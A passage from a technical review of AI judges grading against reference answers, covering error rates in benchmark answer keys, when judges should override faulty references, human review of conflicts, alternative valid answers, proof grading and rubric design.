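Answer keys (the full sets of reference answers for a test) also contain errors when people write them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found pervasive errors in popular tests and released cleaned versions of fifteen of them. More recent audits have quantified such errors.

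- According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organization FutureHouse compared answers from that test, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, with the published literature.
- Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the repair of a set of advanced maths problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted.
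- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used five copies of an AI agent to check the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations.
- For *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts checked the references in a test that asks models to turn questions into database queries.

| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
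| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems |
| MedCalc-Bench | 26.6% of answers flagged as likely errors |
| Database queries | An estimated 12% to 23% of references defective |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and its 42% includes errors anywhere in a problem, not just in the answer. The MedCalc-Bench figure counts answers that the AI agents suspected were wrong, although physicians reviewed seven of these cases and agreed with the agents on all of them.

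Wrong reference answers come from several sources. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. In MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted values from patients' notes and in one case seems to have confused albumin with hemoglobin. Elsewhere, a program counted one part of a coma score twice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to older datasets, whose wrong labels developers copied into newer tests without checking.

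Easier tests seem to have better answer keys. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and people checked its findings. About 30 questions had some fault, but only about one had a wrong key. Nearly all the others had problems with the automatic grading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. It manually checked only questions that at most one model had answered correctly, so it could have missed others.

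In the most detailed audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, combining expert reviews with repeated attempts by several models. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some revisions fixed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which doesn't affect grading.

On the questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 percentage points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its score on the whole test rose by 9.95 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its performance on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. The order of the seven models on the whole test barely changed, but on the revised questions GPT-5.2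 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in first place when the corrected key was used.

A corrected key can still be disputed. One question was about a method in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because hardware introduces small numerical differences between the two runs. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value, but an engineer could reasonably defend either answer.

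### Why a nearly right reference does the most harm

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how the quality of the reference affects a judge, using the same five judges and human grades as in their main experiment. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so they could use its human-checked answers as references. They also tried references with a subtle mistake and random references unrelated to the question.

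| Reference | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the expert ones, so Krumdick and colleagues conclude that developers can have people verify a model's answers instead of writing their own. The remaining difference may partly reflect how they collected the human grades. The graders saw the expert references and were supposed to treat them as correct, so a judge with the same references would agree with the graders even where a reference was wrong.

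The experts verified each reference answer for the finance questions at least twice, so probably few of these answers are wrong. But small slips got through. One question gives the value of some property-backed securities as $550,750,000, while the reference uses $550,744,248.99. The final ratio is 34.53% either way.

Random references gave about the same kappa as no reference. A judge that receives an answer about telephone leases for a question about triangles has nothing to compare, so it probably relies on its own knowledge. A subtly wrong reference is much easier to follow. GPT-4's wrong answer to the triangle question uses the right formula and coordinates, and a correct candidate answer matches it line by line until one term has a different sign. A judge that trusts the reference will take that difference for the candidate's mistake.

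The errors fit this explanation. With subtly wrong references, the judges rarely passed wrong answers but often failed correct ones. This pattern did not appear with random references. The difference matches the swap tests of Lee and colleagues, where most judges overrode absurd references more often than plausible ones.

A kappa of 0.21 also overstates how well a faithful judge would do. Almost every candidate answer, right or wrong, conflicts with a subtly wrong reference. A judge that followed such references perfectly would reject nearly every answer, and its kappa would be about 0. The five judges scored higher only because they sometimes accepted answers that contradicted the reference. In most of these cases the judge made a mistake, such as stating that the answer agreed with the reference when it didn't.

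In a few cases, though, GPT-4o explicitly overruled the reference. One question asked about the difference between an annuity (a product that pays a regular income) and an IRA (an American retirement account with tax advantages). The reference had swapped the two definitions, but Phi-4's answer had them the right way round. The prompt told GPT-4o that the reference was always correct, but GPT-4o wrote that the reference contained significant inaccuracies and marked Phi-4's answer as correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this only with GPT-4o.

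A judge that follows a wrong reference can fail a correct answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave a general condition, *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1), which is correct and includes pairs missing from the reference. For example, (9, 2) satisfies it because 81 + 4 = 85 and 5 × (18 − 1) = 85. The judge, GPT-5 mini, failed the answer because its instructions said to treat the reference as correct.

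Ballon and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which GPT-5 mini and another judge disagreed, and found that 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference. They also found references that were wrong only because the question had changed. The original versions of 61 problems included an image, which was usually missing from the dataset. For 28 of these problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong.

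### When overriding pays

GPT-4o was right to reject the reference answer on annuities, but a judge that overrides its references will also reject some correct ones. Whether overriding improves its grading overall depends on how accurate the judge and the references are.

Let *a* be the share of questions the judge would answer correctly and *k* the share of correct references. Assume that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake. They then agree only when both are right, which happens on a share *ak* of the questions. On all the others, the judge's answer conflicts with the reference. The judge is right and the reference wrong on a share *a*(1 − *k*), so

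P(judge right | conflict) = *a*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ak*)

The reference is right and the judge wrong on a share *k*(1 − *a*). Comparing the two shares gives the condition for overriding:

*a*(1 − *k*) > *k*(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > *k*

So when the judge and the reference answer disagree, the judge is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than the answer key. The table shows what this means for 1,000 questions.

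| Key accuracy | Judge accuracy | Only judge right | Only key right | Both wrong | Judge right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 31% |
| 95% | 98% | 49 | 19 | 1 | 71% |
| 70% | 80% | 240 | 140 | 60 | 55% |

A judge that is right 90% of the time would still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a good answer key. If the key is poor, even a judge that is right 80% of the time would be right in slightly more than half of their disagreements.

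Hard tests often have poor answer keys, but judges are also weaker on those tests, so a poor key alone doesn't justify letting judges override it. The best of the seven models scored 48% on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. If about 74% of the original key was sound, a judge with 48% accuracy would be right in only 19% of its conflicts with the key. A judge with 85% accuracy would be right in about 60%. The case for overriding can therefore change quickly as models improve.

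These figures are only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. A judge and a key can share a mistake, especially if a model wrote the key or the wrong answer is tempting. If the 95% key and the 80% judge give the same wrong answer on 3% of the questions and otherwise never err together, the judge alone is right on 2% of the questions and the key alone on 17%. The judge is then right in 11% of conflicts instead of 17%. For the 98% judge, sharing mistakes on 1% of the questions would raise this share from 71% to 80%.

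The condition *a* > *k* stays the same, because a shared mistake adds equally to both error rates. However, shared mistakes produce no conflict, so neither overriding nor checking conflicts will find them. In these examples, the 80% judge shares three fifths of the key's errors, and the 98% judge shares one fifth.

Models also share mistakes with one another, so their agreement on an answer is much weaker evidence against a key that gives a different one than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity test questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these questions and found the key right in 65.4% of cases and wrong in 23.8%. In the rest, both answers were wrong or the evidence was unclear.

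A panel of judges may therefore be a poor check on a single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by the scoring model Jev. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. The paper counts an answer as an error when it differs from the dataset's label, so a few of the 84 may be mistakes in the labels. But a developer can't identify those from the models' agreement.

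### Recording the suspected error separately

Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to always grade as if the reference were correct, even when it looked wrong, and to record any error in a separate notes field. The AI judges had no such field and could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", so when GPT-4o judged the annuity reference to be wrong, it could record that only by changing the grade.

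A developer can apply the same rule to AI judges:

1. Grade every candidate answer as if the reference were right.
2. In a separate call, have a strong model answer each question several times without seeing the reference or any candidate answer.
3. If its answer conflicts with the reference, record both answers and the model's reasons, but leave the grades alone.
4. Send the conflict to a person who knows the subject.
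5. If the reference is wrong, correct it or remove the question, then regrade every candidate on that question.

The separate call matters because a judge has to solve the question to suspect an error in the reference. Combining grading and checking in one prompt encourages the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which the developer is trying to keep out of the grade. Seeing the reference can also weaken the check, since judges tend to go along with a false reference when they have little knowledge of the subject. The separate call adds only modest computation, because the developer checks each question once, however many candidates answer it.

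The table compares this rule with the alternatives, using the same examples as before. It shows the share of questions on which the grading standard is correct, assuming the person is always right.

| Rule | Judge 80% accurate | Judge 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the reference | 95% | 95% |
| Let the judge override in every conflict | 80% | 98% |
| Send conflicts to a person, no shared mistakes | 100% | 100% |
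| Send conflicts to a person, some shared mistakes | 97% | 99% |

If the judge overrides the reference in every conflict, its own answer is always the standard, and the standard's accuracy is *a*, just as it would be with no reference. Having a person settle the conflicts improves the key with either judge, but the weaker judge gives that person more to review. If the judge and the key share no mistakes, the weaker judge raises 240 conflicts per 1,000 questions to find 50 errors in the key, while the stronger one raises 69 to find the same 50.

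Better ways of choosing which questions to review can save some of this work. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers from the pattern of answers. When the method was applied to answers from 114 models on seven tests, 81% of the questions it flagged turned out to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. That is far better than the 24% for majority disagreement in cybersecurity, although the tests were different and the 81% includes questions with no single right answer.

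Correcting only the references that contradict the models leaves the key biased, because the reviewer never sees wrong references that match the models' answers. The corrected key will therefore tend to inflate the models' scores. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* guarded against this by giving its experts all 73 flagged references mixed with 80 unflagged ones. Forty of the unflagged references came from the 305 questions on which the test had never rejected an answer from any of the four models. The experts saw no model answers and couldn't tell which references were under suspicion. The audit found that defects were less likely to be discovered on questions where the test had rejected nothing. Those 305 questions also contributed three quarters of the uncertainty in its estimate, so sampling more of them would have reduced that uncertainty most.

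Zhai and colleagues also left the final decision to people. Their models attempted each question eight times, and if strong models repeatedly failed to reproduce the reference answer, experts could review it again. But the team didn't treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was right.

### Letting the judge decide

The main argument for letting the judge decide is that people are slow, expensive and sometimes less capable than the model. FrontierMath partly supports this. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid. The corrected version, released a month later, changed or removed 42% of the problems. Expert mathematicians had vetted these problems, so models can now help find many errors that experts missed. A strong judge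 would probably have been right in many of its conflicts with the original key. Even so, Epoch AI published new scores only after a thorough human review.

Overriding the reference can also make grading inconsistent, because the judge decides separately for each candidate answer. GPT-4o accepted Phi-4's account of annuities after reading it next to the faulty reference. If another model had given an equally correct but less clear account, GPT-4o might have followed the reference and failed that answer. Scores would then depend partly on how persuasive each answer was. A different judge would override the reference on different questions, so the developer couldn't compare the two judges' scores. The faulty reference would also stay in the answer key unless somebody read the judge's explanations.

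One compromise is to allow overrides only when the judge is very confident. The condition *a* > *k* then applies only to those questions, where the judge is probably more accurate than usual. The developer would still have to measure that accuracy, because Jev was confident in its 84 errors too. A model's confidence may also be a weak sign of faults in the test. After Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

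If nobody is available to settle the conflicts, the developer can leave out the disputed questions. Zhai and colleagues note that keeping a faulty question distorts scores, while removing a sound one mainly reduces coverage. But the lost coverage can be large and uneven. If the key is 95% accurate and the judge 80%, 190 of the 240 disputed questions have correct references, and these are the questions that are hard for the judge. Removing them would make the test easier and raise most models' scores. This matters less in training, where the developer can usually spare some questions, than in an evaluation meant to show what a model can't do.

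## Grading answers that the reference fits only loosely

Even a correct reference answer may not settle the verdict, because a candidate answer can differ from it without being wrong. The table gives an example of each main way this happens.

| What differs | Question | Reference | Candidate answer | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another valid answer | Name a prime number between 20 and 30 | 23 | 29 | Whether 29 is prime |
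| Coarser or finer answer | Where in Australia does Dame Edna Everage come from? | Moonee Ponds | Melbourne | Whether the city is precise enough |
| Partial list | Where does the Rhine begin and end? | The North Sea | The Swiss Alps and the North Sea | Whether the Rhine begins in the Alps |
| Another method | Prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² | A proof by induction | A proof that pairs the first number with the last, and so on | Whether the pairing also works when *n* is odd |
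| Extra claim | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Jane Austen | Jane Austen, in 1813 | Whether the date is right, and whether it matters |

The candidate's answer can also be incomplete. If the reference lists both the source and the mouth of the Rhine and the candidate names only the North Sea, the judge must decide whether to accept a partial answer.

If the candidate matches the reference, the judge can mark it correct. Otherwise the judge may have to decide from its own knowledge whether the candidate is correct, as it would without a reference. Both the judge's opinion of the candidate and the answer it would give itself then matter. Suppose 70 of 100 candidate answers match the reference, 15 clearly contradict it and 15 do neither. Even if the judge never overrides the reference, its beliefs can decide the last 15 verdicts.

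If a question asks for a prime number and the reference is 23, a judge that accepts 29 isn't overriding the reference. It breaks no instruction, whereas GPT-4o broke its instructions when it rejected "Joyce John II", an answer that matched the reference. Telling the judge to use only the reference wouldn't help, because 23 contains no information about 29. The judge would have to either reject every unlisted answer or use its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a single gold reference for each question.

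Gemini's verdict on the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat* is borderline because the reference and the candidate answered different readings of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* notes that a real user might have noticed this and asked a follow-up.

### Short answers missing from the list

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often graders reject correct short answers. On 141 answers to factual questions, a program that required an exact match with one of the listed references rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser program, which accepted any answer that contained a reference, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

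An AI judge can recognize paraphrases of the reference answers, but it can't use the references to determine whether a different answer is correct. In another set, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that the dataset labelled as wrong but that people judged to be factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, a judge limited to the references was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly on questions with incomplete references.

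The instructions may explain some of this strictness. In the study's main test, these judges had instructions to accept true alternative answers but to use only the supplied evidence, which was a list of references that couldn't confirm an alternative. The judges could have flagged such answers for review, but they left only about 0.5% of answers unscored.

Not all of these cases involve a loose fit. One reference is out of date and wrongly gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so a judge limited to the references gave the correct answer, Columbus, a score of 0. The same judge also gave 0 to Melbourne as Dame Edna's home, but in that case the reference is correct, just narrower than the answer.

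Averaging several verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Feng and colleagues separate the judge's lasting error on an answer, *u*, from the part that varies between runs, *w*, so that the score is

*s* = *Y* + *u* + *w*

Averaging *R* independent runs divides the standard deviation of *w* by √*R* but leaves *u* unchanged. If a judge gives a correct answer a score of 0.3 on average, when it should get 1, *u* is −0.7. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, but the average is still 0.7 too low.

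Using different judges helps only if their lasting errors differ. Judges limited to the same list all lack the same answer, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction. This argument rests on the algebra, since Feng and colleagues didn't test a panel of judges.

### Adding facts from outside

Their own method, FactForm, gives the judge a source other than its memory.

1. A model searches Wikipedia and writes a short note on the facts. It sees only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence the search.
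2. The judge compares the candidate with the references. If they match, the answer counts as correct and the judge doesn't consult the note.
3. If they don't match, the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts the candidate.
4. If the candidate differs from the references and the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge.

The judge records these decisions on a fixed form, and a program turns them into a score. An answer accepted only on the judge's own knowledge gets 0.75 instead of 1. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, but errors in other details don't count. The judge's overall estimate of whether the answer is correct makes up 10% of the final score.

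The researchers tested the method on 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them, of which 384 were clearly correct or incorrect. The table shows each grader's average score for wrong answers, how far its average score for correct answers fell below 1, and the mean of those two errors. Lower is better in every column.

| Grader | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
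| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm without the note | about 0.06 | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Even without the note, FactForm graded correct answers less harshly than the judges limited to the references. One likely reason is that its form lets the judge use its own knowledge when the references don't settle the matter. Relying on the judge's own beliefs therefore seems to have improved the grades. The note improved the grades further and took the place of some of those beliefs.

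The judge's own knowledge still decided about 13% of the answers, while the note decided about 26%. Both shares would probably be lower in ordinary use, because half the sample consisted of answers that the dataset labelled as wrong. When the judge rejected an answer based on its own knowledge, people found the answer correct about 10% of the time.

The note can also cause errors. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale. The reference answer is 8, but a loosely worded note described gales as covering 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted 9.

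All the results in the table come from one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 answers that every method scored, FactForm's mean error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for judges with only the references. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that FactForm helps with that model. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer as a judge with references. Feng and colleagues concede that matching is hard to beat when the references are complete and current, so the extra cost is worth paying mainly when the reference list has gaps.

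### Errors that judges share

For *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote riddles for dozens of communities and graded 68,067 distinct answers from AI models. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The reference is "Schicksalstag" (day of fate), which refers to 9 November. A grader accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" (the Germans' day of fate) and labelled it a different valid answer.

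Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded many of the same answers as the human graders, with the same information. The judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers labelled as different but valid, compared with about 5% of those labelled simply as correct. This weakness is not visible in the judges' overall agreement with the human graders. Their kappas on whether an answer was correct were 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 between two people.

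The 25% to 29% figure is uncertain because two people often disagreed about the detailed labels, including whether a correct answer should count as "different", with a kappa of 0.41 at best. Still, inconsistent labelling alone probably can't explain a fivefold difference.

If the two judges' errors were independent, both would reject only about 7% of the valid answers that differ from the reference (0.25 × 0.29). But they shared about two thirds of their errors overall, so the true figure is probably much higher, and requiring the judges to agree would leave many errors undetected.

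They also shared errors in the other direction. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Strong models may write more convincing wrong answers, or the judges may hold the same false beliefs. A preference for its own model family could explain why the Gemini judge accepted Gemini's answers, but not why DeepSeek did. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare these accepted answers with the answers each judge would have given, so the figures don't show whether the errors came from the judges' beliefs or from general leniency.

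### Longer answers

A longer answer contains more claims, so it can differ from the reference in more ways. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o graded answers about Korean fire-safety law against the National Fire Agency's official replies. It rejected 15% of the correct answers but accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones.

The false negatives occurred mostly when the official reply was short. GPT-4o tended to mark an answer down for giving more specific details than the reply contained. It had to judge whether the answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", but the prompt included no rule for extra details. The false positives included generic answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

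The comparison wasn't quite even, because the two researchers who graded the answers had the relevant laws, while GPT-4o had only the question, the official reply and the candidate answer. If an answer included a detail that wasn't in the official reply, the researchers could look it up, but GPT-4o could only accept it, reject it or rely on what it had learned about Korean law in training. Some of the false negatives may therefore be due as much to missing evidence as to poor judgement.

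### Proofs that take another route

A mathematical proof has no short answer to match. A reference solution shows one way to reach the conclusion, and a judge may mark down a valid proof for reaching it another way.

Judges can rely too much on a worked solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on school and textbook questions. When given a correct solution or none, the models were off by an average of 4% to 12% of the available marks. When given a deliberately false solution, they were off by 29% to 60%, and they gave some correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from it. The models had graded well without a solution, so they probably could have recognized many of those answers as correct. A valid proof that takes a different route from the reference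 might also lose marks, although it doesn't contradict the reference the way a correct answer contradicts a false solution.

On average, reference solutions don't seem to make judges too harsh on proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) had experts mark 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, with instructions to credit valid alternative approaches. The table shows how many points higher than the experts each judge marked on average.

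| Judge | No reference | With reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 |

The reference solutions made every judge stricter, but all six remained too generous. o3 doesn't seem to have lowered its marks for every proof. When it had both the reference solution and a marking scheme (a list of steps with points), it gave good proofs 0.8 points more on average than it did without them. But this average covers all the good proofs, so some that took a different route from the reference could still have lost marks.

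Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, also found that AI judges were lenient. They told human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different valid path from the reference. Four of the seven AI judges gave substantially higher marks than the human graders, by 0.18 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human graders passed 67.7%. For these judges, accepting flawed proofs is a bigger problem overall than rejecting unusual ones.

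Some tests can't detect whether a judge is biased against answers that take a different approach from the reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 candidate proofs by putting errors into reference solutions. This lets them control the type and severity of each error, but every proof starts from the reference's approach, so a judge with this bias could still score well.

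A developer can tell the judge to allow other methods. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference solution as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows one method that works but doesn't rule out others. The judge still has to check any other method on its own, which weaker judges may not be able to do. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues compared flexible instructions, which allowed equivalent steps, with strict ones, which penalized any deviation from the marking scheme. o3's average error was 0.96 points with the flexible version and 1.10 with the strict one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.34 with the flexible version and 1.23 with the strict one. The strict version probably helped Gemini by making it less lenient, but it would also penalize a valid proof that the marking scheme didn't cover.

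*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges given a reference solution were as accurate as the strongest models at passing or failing olympiad proofs. The paper contrasts this with a study without references, in which cheap judges were about 10% less accurate. This suggests that a reference solution can help a cheap judge considerably. It helps less when a proof takes a different route from the reference, so cheap judges may be less accurate on those proofs.

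Unfinished proofs are harder still to grade. A grading prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives 7 points to any complete and correct proof, whatever method it uses. But it generally gives the 1 point for partial progress only for steps that the grading guidelines mention, so a candidate that gets halfway by a different method will usually score 0. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, point out that solving a problem by one method doesn't tell a judge how far someone has got with another. To judge that, it needs to know whether the other method can be completed.

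### Choosing a remedy

For short answers, the simplest remedy is a list of accepted answers. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives the judge a main reference and a list of other acceptable answers, each of which earns full credit. Somebody decides in advance which alternatives are valid, and that decision applies to every candidate. The judge's beliefs then matter only for answers that aren't on the list.

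The list will rarely be complete at the start, but developers can extend it as they grade. Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers label the ten most common unscored answers to each riddle, and applied each label to every model that had given the same answer. Each label settled about 1.5 responses on average. A developer could add the accepted answers to the list and regrade, which would also correct some earlier false negatives.

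A stated tolerance suits answers that differ from the reference in precision or detail. The developer might accept a city when the reference is a suburb, or any number within 1% of the reference. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* has the judge accept equivalent date and number formats, as well as extra details that don't change or contradict the answer. Under that rule, "Jane Austen, in 1813" passes, and the judge doesn't need to know when the novel came out. "Jane Austen, in 1913" would also pass, which is fine for a question about the author but not for a test of factual accuracy.

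Tolerances remove the judge's discretion over how close an answer must be to the reference, but they can't establish whether a different answer is also correct. If a question asks for a prime between 20 and 30 and the reference is 23, no margin around 23 would accept 29 and reject 24. The developer could instead replace the reference with a rule that accepts any prime in that range, which a program can check.

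Proofs can be worded in too many ways for a list of accepted answers, but a judge can work with several reference solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues collected solutions from an online maths forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro group them by similarity. For each candidate proof, the model found the closest group and used it as the reference. Compared with grading without a reference, this raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.42 on one set of olympiad proofs and from 0.43 to 0.55 on another, as measured by a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones.

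This comparison doesn't show how much the choice of solutions helped, because a single fixed solution might have produced some of the same gain. The method also depends on someone having published a similar proof. If a candidate uses a new idea, the closest group may still take a different route. One grading step treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the candidate, so a poor match could lead the judge to penalize valid work.

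A person can grade the answers that these remedies don't settle, but it's hard to know which ones to send because judges don't reliably report when they can't decide. Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice and found that "cannot judge" was among the least repeatable verdicts. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received it were correct, though each grader used it on a few dozen answers at most.

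Disagreement between AI judges is another possible signal. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers that split the AI judges, more than eight times the rate on other answers. Disagreement therefore identifies hard cases, but one person's opinion may not settle them. It also misses errors that the judges share, and most of the errors were of this kind.

The relation between the candidate and the reference might be a more reliable trigger for human review. The developer could mark in advance which questions have more than one valid answer. On those, the judge would decide only whether a candidate matches an accepted answer, and every other candidate would go to a person, however confident the judge was. This would keep most of the judge's beliefs out of those verdicts, but it would give the person a lot of work, because they would also see every wrong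 answer.

Developers who can't have people review every undecided answer can have them check a random sample, use it to estimate how many undecided answers are correct, and adjust the score. Leaving the undecided answers out can distort the score. Suppose a judge correctly decides 90 of 100 answers, accepting 54 of them, and 8 of the 10 undecided answers are correct. The true score is 62%, but leaving out the undecided answers gives 60%, and counting them as wrong gives 54%.

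## Using a rubric in place of a reference answer

A rubric suits long answers because it lists what an answer must contain without prescribing one complete answer. The judge decides whether the candidate answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. If every criterion carries positive points, with *k*ⱼ for a criterion and *w*ⱼ for its points, the score is

score = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *J*(*q*, *k*ⱼ, *c*, *b*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

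where *J* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's belief *b* is still in the formula. How much it matters depends on what the criteria contain.

### Criteria with and without the answer

In the telephone lease question from Krumdick and colleagues, the payments total $21,000 over 24 months, or $875 a month, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. Suppose a candidate answer adds the first two payments and gives $12,000, and one of the two judges grading it makes the same mistake.

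| Criterion | Judge believes $7,875 | Judge believes $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is correct | Not met | Met |
| States that the expense is $7,875 | Not met | Not met |

With the first criterion, the judge has to solve the problem, just as it would without a reference. The second criterion contains the answer, as a short reference would, so both judges can reach the right verdict by comparing two numbers, without solving the problem themselves.

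Most rubrics mix the two kinds. If a 10-point rubric gives 8 points for stated facts and 2 for "the explanation is accurate", the judge's beliefs can affect at most 2 points, if it follows the other criteria. A developer can test whether it does by changing $7,875 to another figure and checking whether the verdicts change too, as Lee and colleagues did with references.

Several papers require the answer to appear in the criterion. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of 820 reasoning problems, asks for "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" instead of "Calculates the length of side AB". *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) adds that a criterion with several acceptable answers should list them. For example, a criterion that checks whether a response names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize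 in Physics should give all three names. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls for criteria that a judge can apply without knowing the subject.

Some knowledge is hard to put into a rubric. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics and use them to grade 302 responses. Five AI judges then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The best judge, GPT-5.4, differed from the human scores by about 10 percentage points on average, and the other four were too lenient overall. All five had the most trouble with criteria that relied on a native speaker's unstated sense of the culture. Only one person graded each response, so some of the difference may come from that person's taste.

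A smaller study suggests the same weakness. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a policy assistant for students on two criteria. Its weighted kappa with the human graders was 0.40 on whether an answer stuck to its source text, which the judge could consult, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. The judge was also more generous than the human graders on correctness. The two criteria may also differ in how hard they are for people to apply.

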